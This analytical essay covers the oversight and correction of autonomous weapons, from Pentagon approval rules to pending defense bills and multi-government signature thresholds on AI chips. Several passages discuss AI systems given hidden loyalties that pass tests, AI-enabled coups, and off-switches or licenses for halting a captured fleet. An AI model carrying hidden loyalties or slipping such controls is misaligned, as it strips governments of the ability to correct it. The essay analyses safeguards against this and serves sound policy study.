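Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

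Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals. So are weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle under an operator's supervision, as long as they attack objects and not people. The directive probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to officers, because such software is not a weapon. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which could bring many more software updates under review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update.

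In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals if any of the four reviewing officials asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole, since there will nearly always be an urgent need in a war. However, the waiver covers only the approvals, and the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

There is little evidence on how the senior review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that either no program had the features that trigger the review, or those that did had received waivers. So nobody outside the Pentagon can say how long a review takes or how often it ends in refusal.

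### Correcting a drone that mistakes tankers for missile launchers

Suppose the Army fields a drone that searches an area for mobile missile launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval. It has passed both senior reviews. Three months later, operators discover that it sometimes classifies civilian water tankers as launchers, and engineers propose to retrain its recognition model on thousands of new images of tankers.

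The commander can ground the drones that day. The directive requires the Army to give operators clear procedures for deactivating the weapon, and it doesn't require anyone's approval to use those procedures. The commander could also keep the drones away from roads. The unit could switch to a mode in which an operator picks each target, if the approved design includes one. But the commander cannot install a homemade fix, because the directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and certification.

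Suspending the drones therefore takes one person's decision, while altering them takes several.

| Step | Who could stop or delay it | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Ground the drones | Higher commanders, if troops depend on the drones | The secretary |
| Retrain the model | The supplier, if the Army needs its help | Nobody in the Pentagon, unless the contract allows it |
| Test the new model | Army testers and the director of operational testing | The secretary |
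| Review its legality | Army and Pentagon lawyers | The secretary, though he cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful |
| Decide whether it needs a new senior review | The Army, with advice from a working group | The secretary |
| Carry out the senior review, if needed | Any of the three officials | The deputy secretary, by waiver, or the secretary |

The amount of testing depends on what the fix changes. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon must test every further change to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. For example, if the change affects how the drone behaves while searching, testers examine that behavior. If it affects how the drone moves from searching to attacking, the director of operational testing may order new operational tests of the whole system. A retrained recognition model could arguably fall into either category, because what the drone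 recognizes determines when it attacks.

The retrained drone needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the senior officials approved, so that the approval no longer covers it. Retraining on more pictures of tankers does not change the missions or the intended targets. It is harder to say whether it substantially changes the algorithm, because the code may be identical while millions of the model's internal parameters have changed.

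The directive does not name an official to settle this. The Army has to submit any weapon that needs approval, so it probably makes the first judgment, and a working group of Pentagon offices can advise if the Army asks. An Army office in a hurry has good reason to call the change minor. The engineers may indeed have intended only a minor change, but the experiments on language models showed that narrow training sometimes changes a model's behavior in ways nobody intended.

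The review is also poorly suited to software. Formal development starts at an acquisition milestone for a large program and after a preliminary design review for a smaller one. Two weeks of retraining may include neither, so it is unclear when the first set of approvals would be due.

Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that testers have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behavior. This requirement concerns the engineers' speed, and the directive sets no deadline for the reviewers.

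### Are the reviewers veto players?

A veto player has to be able to stop a change that everyone above them wants. The three officials who approve fielding don't meet that test, because they all answer to the secretary of war. If the under secretary for policy refuses to sign, the other two can get around the refusal only through a waiver. The directive gives the secretary no explicit power to overrule the officials, but he could order them to sign or have the directive rewritten, because federal law puts the whole department under his authority and a deputy secretary approved the directive.

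The reviewers are therefore the secretary's subordinates. The supplier is the only actor in the table that does not work for the secretary, so it is the only one that might be a veto player over the repair.

A reviewer can still delay a fix for a long time, because the secretary cannot settle a dispute until he hears about it. He will hear within hours if the drones have just hit a convoy of tankers on live television, but the reviewer's objection may never reach him if they have only misclassified a few tankers on a training range.

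One way to tell delay from deadlock is to ask whether one person's order would end the wait. Such an order would end the wait for the tanker fix. In the fall of 2026, Hegseth similarly issued a memo to reform the approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes those processes as historically lengthy. More testers and computers would also shorten a delay, but they would not resolve a deadlock, because the people involved disagree about what they want.

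A delay is harder to tell from a refusal when several governments share a force. Suppose A, B and C each have their own version of the directive, and each must approve the retrained model before the shared fleet can use it. Nobody has authority over all three governments. If C likes the fleet as it is, it can block the retrained model without an open veto by saying that its tests are still running. A and B might wait months before they realize that C is refusing.

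The three governments could agree that silence counts as approval after 60 days, which would force C to object openly. But an overworked testing office would then sometimes approve a model by accident.

### Test first or install first?

Strict approval rules exist because fixes can be faulty. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An equally bad update to a fleet of armed drones could kill people before anyone reversed it.

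Delays in correcting a weapon can also kill people. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery had failed to track the missile because a timing error had built up in its software. The Army had already written a fix, but it did not reach Dhahran until the next day. Shipping caused that delay, but a review that took as long would have left the soldiers in the same danger.

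Which danger is greater depends on how likely the fix is to be bad and how long the tests take. Suppose the Army's drones encounter 100 water tankers a week and the current model misclassifies 2 of them as launchers. A good retrained model would misclassify none. A bad one would misclassify 10 a week, and the Army would need four weeks to notice and return to the old model. A full test also takes four weeks and always detects a bad model.

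If the Army tests first, the old model keeps flying and makes 8 mistakes during the test. If the Army installs the new model at once, it makes 40 mistakes if the model is bad and none if it is good. Testing first is better only if the chance of a bad model is above 20 percent. If the same test took one week, testing first would be better if that chance was above about 6 percent.

So faster testing strengthens the case for strict approval. That makes the Pentagon's budget request for this year look shortsighted. The request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). With fewer people, the office would have to test more slowly or less thoroughly.

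This changes if the commander can ground the drones during the test. The mistakes then stop immediately, but the drones can't find launchers while they are grounded. If other weapons can find those launchers, there is little reason to hurry. Speed and safety conflict most when soldiers need the faulty drones for protection and have no substitute.

### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. The draft follows the directive in requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The committee tried to make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene in or terminate its attack. The weapon must also have fail-safes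 that allow manual control, and it must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The military could still use autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

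A new incident repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could help considerably in getting the tanker fault recognized. If an operator in one unit stops a drone just before it fires on a tanker, the unit may blame bad light. Similar reports from four units would be much harder to dismiss that way. The records would also predate any argument about whether the drones had a fault, so an official who opposed the repair would find them harder to dispute.

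The final wording could weaken these requirements. S. 4682, a Senate bill with similar provisions (text on govinfo), requires a means of intervention and fail-safes only "to the maximum extent practicable". It requires that operators be able to supervise or stop the weapon only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could then argue that a drone designed to fly without radio contact doesn't need a recall mechanism.

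The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On July 14 a Senate motion to take up the bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216–212 and attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. By the start of September, the Senate's only further action was to consider another motion to take up its bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

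The bill's status in early December is unclear. A late bill would not be unusual, since Trump signed last year's on December 18. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the new Congress will have to start again.

### Harder to weaken and harder to repair

At present, the defense secretary can change the rules for autonomous weapons without approval from anyone outside the executive branch. If the committee's rules became law, repealing them would require a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. An administration that wanted to drop the requirement for human judgment would need the agreement of the House and usually of 60 senators. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both chambers' bills reflect an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

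A statute protects the rules only if someone enforces it. Successive presidents interpreted the 2001 authorization to use force broadly without any change to its text, and "appropriate" is also easy to interpret broadly. Courts may never hear a case about a drone's fail-safes. Congress has other ways to apply pressure. According to Field, the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes two sections that limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons.

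Putting the review into law would also make the reviewers a little more like veto players. If a statute required three named officials to approve a weapon, the secretary could no longer sign in their place or rewrite the requirement. The president could still dismiss an official who refused, but finding a replacement takes time and attracts attention. The effect would depend largely on whether the law kept the deputy secretary's waiver.

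Mistakes in the rules would also be harder to fix. When Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons needed changes, he issued a corrected copy. Suppose Congress requires a fail-safe that switches a drone to manual control whenever it loses its satellite signal, and an enemy learns to jam the signal and then take over the controls. The Pentagon could change a directive within days, but it would have to ask Congress to change the law.

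Congress corrects plain errors. The same Senate bill has two sections of technical corrections to last year's defense act, so a mistake that nobody defends might last about a year. It could last much longer if it suits somebody. For example, if a manufacturer has built its drones around the flawed fail-safe, a few senators from its home state may have enough influence to keep the repair out of the bill. The rule would then be in the same position as the drone fleet that drifted from 4 to 7.

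The plans for a new military command show how much faster the executive branch can act. In June the Senate committee proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). But the next secretary could more easily abolish a command that exists only because of a memo.

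Congress could put the principles that should rarely change into permanent law, such as the requirement that an operator can stop an attack, and leave the test methods to the Pentagon. If it does not trust the Pentagon with the test methods, it could put them in law with a five-year sunset clause. Several sections of the Senate bill extend earlier measures that would otherwise expire, so Congress is used to renewing temporary measures.

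### Reports from suppliers

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill about commercial AI models that the military already uses. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose who has access to their models' parameters and whether the models have evaded safeguards or taken unprompted autonomous actions. The companies would also have to certify every 90 days that this information is still accurate.

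These are duties to report, so they would not add a veto player. They could make corrections easier by helping the Pentagon find faults sooner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, last year's defense act complements them by requiring a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses.

Trump's June memorandum does add an approval requirement. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent the kind of drift that automatic updates caused in the drone fleet, but it also means a supplier that finds a dangerous fault cannot repair it until an official agrees.

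The Banks–Gillibrand bill would at least require the company to tell the official about the fault. Companies would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model. But the seven days begin only once the company discovers that the problem is material. If its engineers spend three months deciding whether a few misclassified tankers are material, the company could still meet the deadline.

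## A proposal for updating the rules on shared AI chips when states disagree

The secretary of war can settle an argument between Pentagon offices over a repair, but nobody has that authority over several governments that share a force. They would have to agree in advance how many of them must approve a change. One detailed proposal for such a rule concerns the chips that train and run AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed chips that would enforce rules agreed between rival states, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model.

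Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that blocks any job the current rules forbid. To change the rules, governments would sign an update with cryptographic keys, and the processor would install the update only if it had enough valid signatures. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and the AI chip would then stop working until its owner installed a new update.

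This hardware does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies it as needing research and development, and cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. The proposal is also mainly about data centers. Petrie and colleagues briefly consider military drones, but warn that it would be very hard to stop an army from swapping out the chip during a conflict. Applying their rules to an AI force, as this section does below, assumes that somebody solves this problem.

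### What an objecting state gets

A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), starts from a rule under which a small group of major states must all sign each update, so any one of them can veto it. Aarne and Petrie favor this rule because updates would then reflect a consensus about danger rather than one side's political goals. They also consider letting a single state halt all AI research on the chips, since that research could affect everyone's survival and arguably needs everyone's consent.

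The drawback is that the state most willing to take risks, Tsebelis's outermost player, decides how strict the rules can be. Aarne and Petrie also describe a more alarming case, in which a state secretly finds a flaw that lets its own chips evade the rules and then vetoes the update that would fix it.

The main alternative is approval by any *k* of *n* parties, for example four of five. A state that objects then needs allies, because blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie put the number at *n* − *k*, but that many refusals would leave *k* signatures, which is enough to approve the update. They worry that a majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or force a leading developer to share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A state might still accept majority approval if it feared another state's dominance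 more than being outvoted.

A baseline ruleset would protect an objector differently. If the current rules expired without a replacement, the chips would revert to a simpler, stricter set instead of shutting down. Small groups of chips could still run anything, and larger ones could run models the authorities had already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It would make losing a vote easier to bear, though they doubt a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

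The proposal would also let a smaller number of states, such as a majority, extend the current rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. Without this option, any state could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. For an AI force, the number of signatures required largely determines whether it keeps running by default. A low number lets a drifted force continue, while a high number lets a few principals ground it by refusing to sign.

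### Five governments and one drone fleet

Suppose two more governments, D and E, join the three that share the drone fleet. A, B and C still want readiness levels of 3, 5 and 8, while D wants 4 and E wants 6. The drones run only a model and settings that enough of the five have signed, and the current version stays in force until enough of them sign another.

| Signatures required | Objectors needed to block a correction | Colluding governments needed to impose a harmful change | Where the fleet gets stuck |
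|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | Anywhere from 3 to 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Anywhere from 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Only at 5 |

If the fleet's readiness drifts to 7, C alone can keep it there when the rule requires five signatures. With four signatures required, the others can outvote C and lower readiness to slightly more than 5, the lowest level E would accept. With three, readiness should end up at 5, as it did under the two-of-three vote.

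Suppose someone proposes an update that makes the drones ignore state C's officers. If all five states must sign, C can block it. If four signatures are enough, the other four states can remove C's control of the fleet, and if three are enough, any three can turn the fleet against the other two.

The two middle columns of the table always add up to six, or *n* + 1 for *n* governments. With each extra signature required, it takes one more conspirator to pass a harmful change and one fewer objector to block a repair, so no change to the threshold improves both.

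Requiring fewer signatures can raise the odds of passing a good repair and a harmful update by very different amounts. Suppose each of five governments has a one-in-five chance of refusing a good repair, and the same chance of backing a harmful update because of bribery, a stolen key or a change of regime. If these chances are independent, a good repair passes 33 percent of the time with five signatures required, 74 percent with four and 94 percent with three. A harmful update passes 0.03 percent of the time with five, 0.7 percent with four and 5.8 percent with three.

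If good and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring four signatures is better than requiring five unless a harmful change is more than 64 times as bad as a failed repair. Requiring only three is better still only if a harmful change is less than four times as bad. These thresholds assume that governments decide independently whether to sign, which is unlikely. If three of them belong to a close alliance, whoever captures one may soon control all three, and a drift that suits one government may also suit its allies.

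### The case for requiring many approvals

A harmful change could easily be more than 64 times as bad if it let somebody seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains that even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, and these people can refuse. An army of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check. The person might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

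The three researchers discuss AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. They recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A different officer could control each small group of weapons, or orders to large groups could require several people's approval. Bigger changes in strategic aims would require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

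Their argument seems even stronger for software updates than for orders, because an order directs one operation, while an update can change whom the drones obey in every later one. Governments that fail to agree on a repair this year can usually try again next year, but whoever captures the fleet may be able to use it to stop anyone from taking it back. This difference is the best reason to require many signatures.

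Extra signatures protect the fleet only if the governments check the update separately. Forethought warns that a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it passes security tests but later acts on someone else's behalf. If all five governments relied on that developer's tests, all five would sign. In one experiment that Forethought cites, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Requiring approval from three governments with access to the training data may therefore be safer than requiring it from five without access.

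Requiring unanimity also helps only before the capture, because once an update has made the drones secretly loyal to C, C can veto the repair. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want institutions to have a veto over military uses of AI research, but similarly concede that hostile actors might capture that veto.

Forethought proposes a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the AI model behaving as intended. But Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner can block any signal telling the chip to stop. In their view, the only reliable remote switch is a license that the chip needs to keep running and that somebody can decline to renew. If the chips in a fleet of drones have three-month licenses, a captured fleet could fight for up to three months after the other governments notice. Shorter licenses would stop it sooner, but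 an enemy could then ground a loyal fleet by cutting off renewals for a few days.

### Different thresholds for different changes

The governments could require more signatures for dangerous changes than for routine ones. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. The five governments might divide up the changes like this:

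| Change | Signatures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend armed patrols for two weeks | 2 | It leaves somebody undefended |
| Set readiness between 4 and 6 | 3 | The range becomes outdated |
| Restore an earlier approved model | 3 | Enemies may know its weaknesses |
| Install a retrained model | 4 | It contains a hidden fault or loyalty |
| Change who commands the fleet, or these thresholds | 5 | One government blocks a needed reform |

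This would deal fairly well with drift. If readiness rose from 4 to 7, three governments could reset it or restore the earlier model, and C could not stop them. The processor could check both changes automatically by testing whether the number is within a range and whether the model matches the digital fingerprint of an approved one.

The chips can't be used to determine whether a retrained model is a repair or a takeover. Labeling updates wouldn't help, because an update containing a hidden loyalty would also be labeled a repair. Retraining therefore needs a high approval threshold, even though it may be the only way to fix a fault that was in every version from the start. If four of the five governments must sign, two that benefit from such a fault can block its removal. The other three could reduce the harm in the meantime by lowering the force's readiness.

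The low thresholds also need protection from misuse. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change who approves later updates. If three signatures were enough for such an update, three governments could remove the other two from the list of signers and then approve any update they liked. The processor should therefore accept a three-signature change only as a number in a settings file or as a model it already recognizes, never as new code.

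Even a harmless-looking suspension of patrols could be abused, because a plotter who needs other forces to stay away could get two governments to ground the fleet at the right moment. The suspension should therefore end automatically, and extending it should take more signatures than starting it.

Mixed thresholds can therefore make drift easier to correct without making it much easier to seize the fleet. They help much less with faults that only retraining can fix.

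### Who chooses the baseline?

If updates instead expire, with no extensions allowed, and the fleet then falls back to a baseline, the choice of baseline could matter more than the number of signatures.

If the baseline sets readiness at 2, A, the most cautious government, prefers it to anything above 4. With five signatures required, only updates between 2 and 4 can pass, so A largely gets its way. If the baseline is 9, C, the most aggressive government, accepts only updates between 7 and 9, so C largely gets its way instead. Requiring four signatures weakens both governments, because updates from 2 to 6 can then pass in the first case and updates from 3 to 9 in the second. If the baseline is 5, the fleet stays at 5 under all three thresholds, because at most two governments want it higher and at most two want it lower.

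The governments would therefore argue about the baseline much as they would have argued about the updates. They would probably all have to agree on it, because the manufacturer would build the baseline into the chips and a government that disliked it could refuse to join.

A baseline that is safe at first may become unsafe. Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could reliably fix its bugs and loopholes later, because forcing users to install the fix would be hard. They also warn against permanently approving a model, since its dangers may become clear only long after release. For the fleet, a rule that sends drones back to port when their license expires would become dangerous once an enemy learned to jam the renewals.

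Letting the governments amend the baseline brings back the original problem. If all five must agree, any one that benefits from a loophole can keep it open. If three are enough, they can remove the minimum that protects the other two. A government may also have to cooperate in installing the new baseline on the drones it physically holds, which would make it a veto player over their repair whatever the formal threshold.

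The governments could limit each baseline to one generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that older AI chips stop being useful for the most advanced development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. Military equipment usually stays in service much longer, but the governments could require new chips every four years and renegotiate the baseline each time. This would work like a sunset clause, but a government could refuse the new chips and split the fleet.

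A complete shutdown would be simpler than any baseline. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and treats shutdown as a reliable last resort when all the chips are in monitored buildings, where an operator can cut the power. That might work for a data center that plans the fleet's patrols, though shutting it down could leave a convoy unprotected, and it would not work for chips inside drones at sea.

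### Checking each other without a shared lock

Governments could also use the chips only to prove what they are running, without giving anyone the power to block an update. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than binding rules, because the other states could respond immediately if one broke it.

They illustrate this with a simple model of two rival blocs. Suppose that winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much to a bloc as keeping the agreement, and that a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth zero. Breaking the agreement first is then worthwhile only if it gives the bloc more than a 74 percent chance of winning the race. Binding rules might raise that chance, because a bloc that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules would face a rival whose chips were still bound by them.

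If the drone fleet worked this way, each government would control its own drones and show the others which model those drones ran. A could repair its drones without C's permission. But C could also make its own drones more aggressive, and the others would have to rely on diplomatic pressure or withdraw from the joint patrols.
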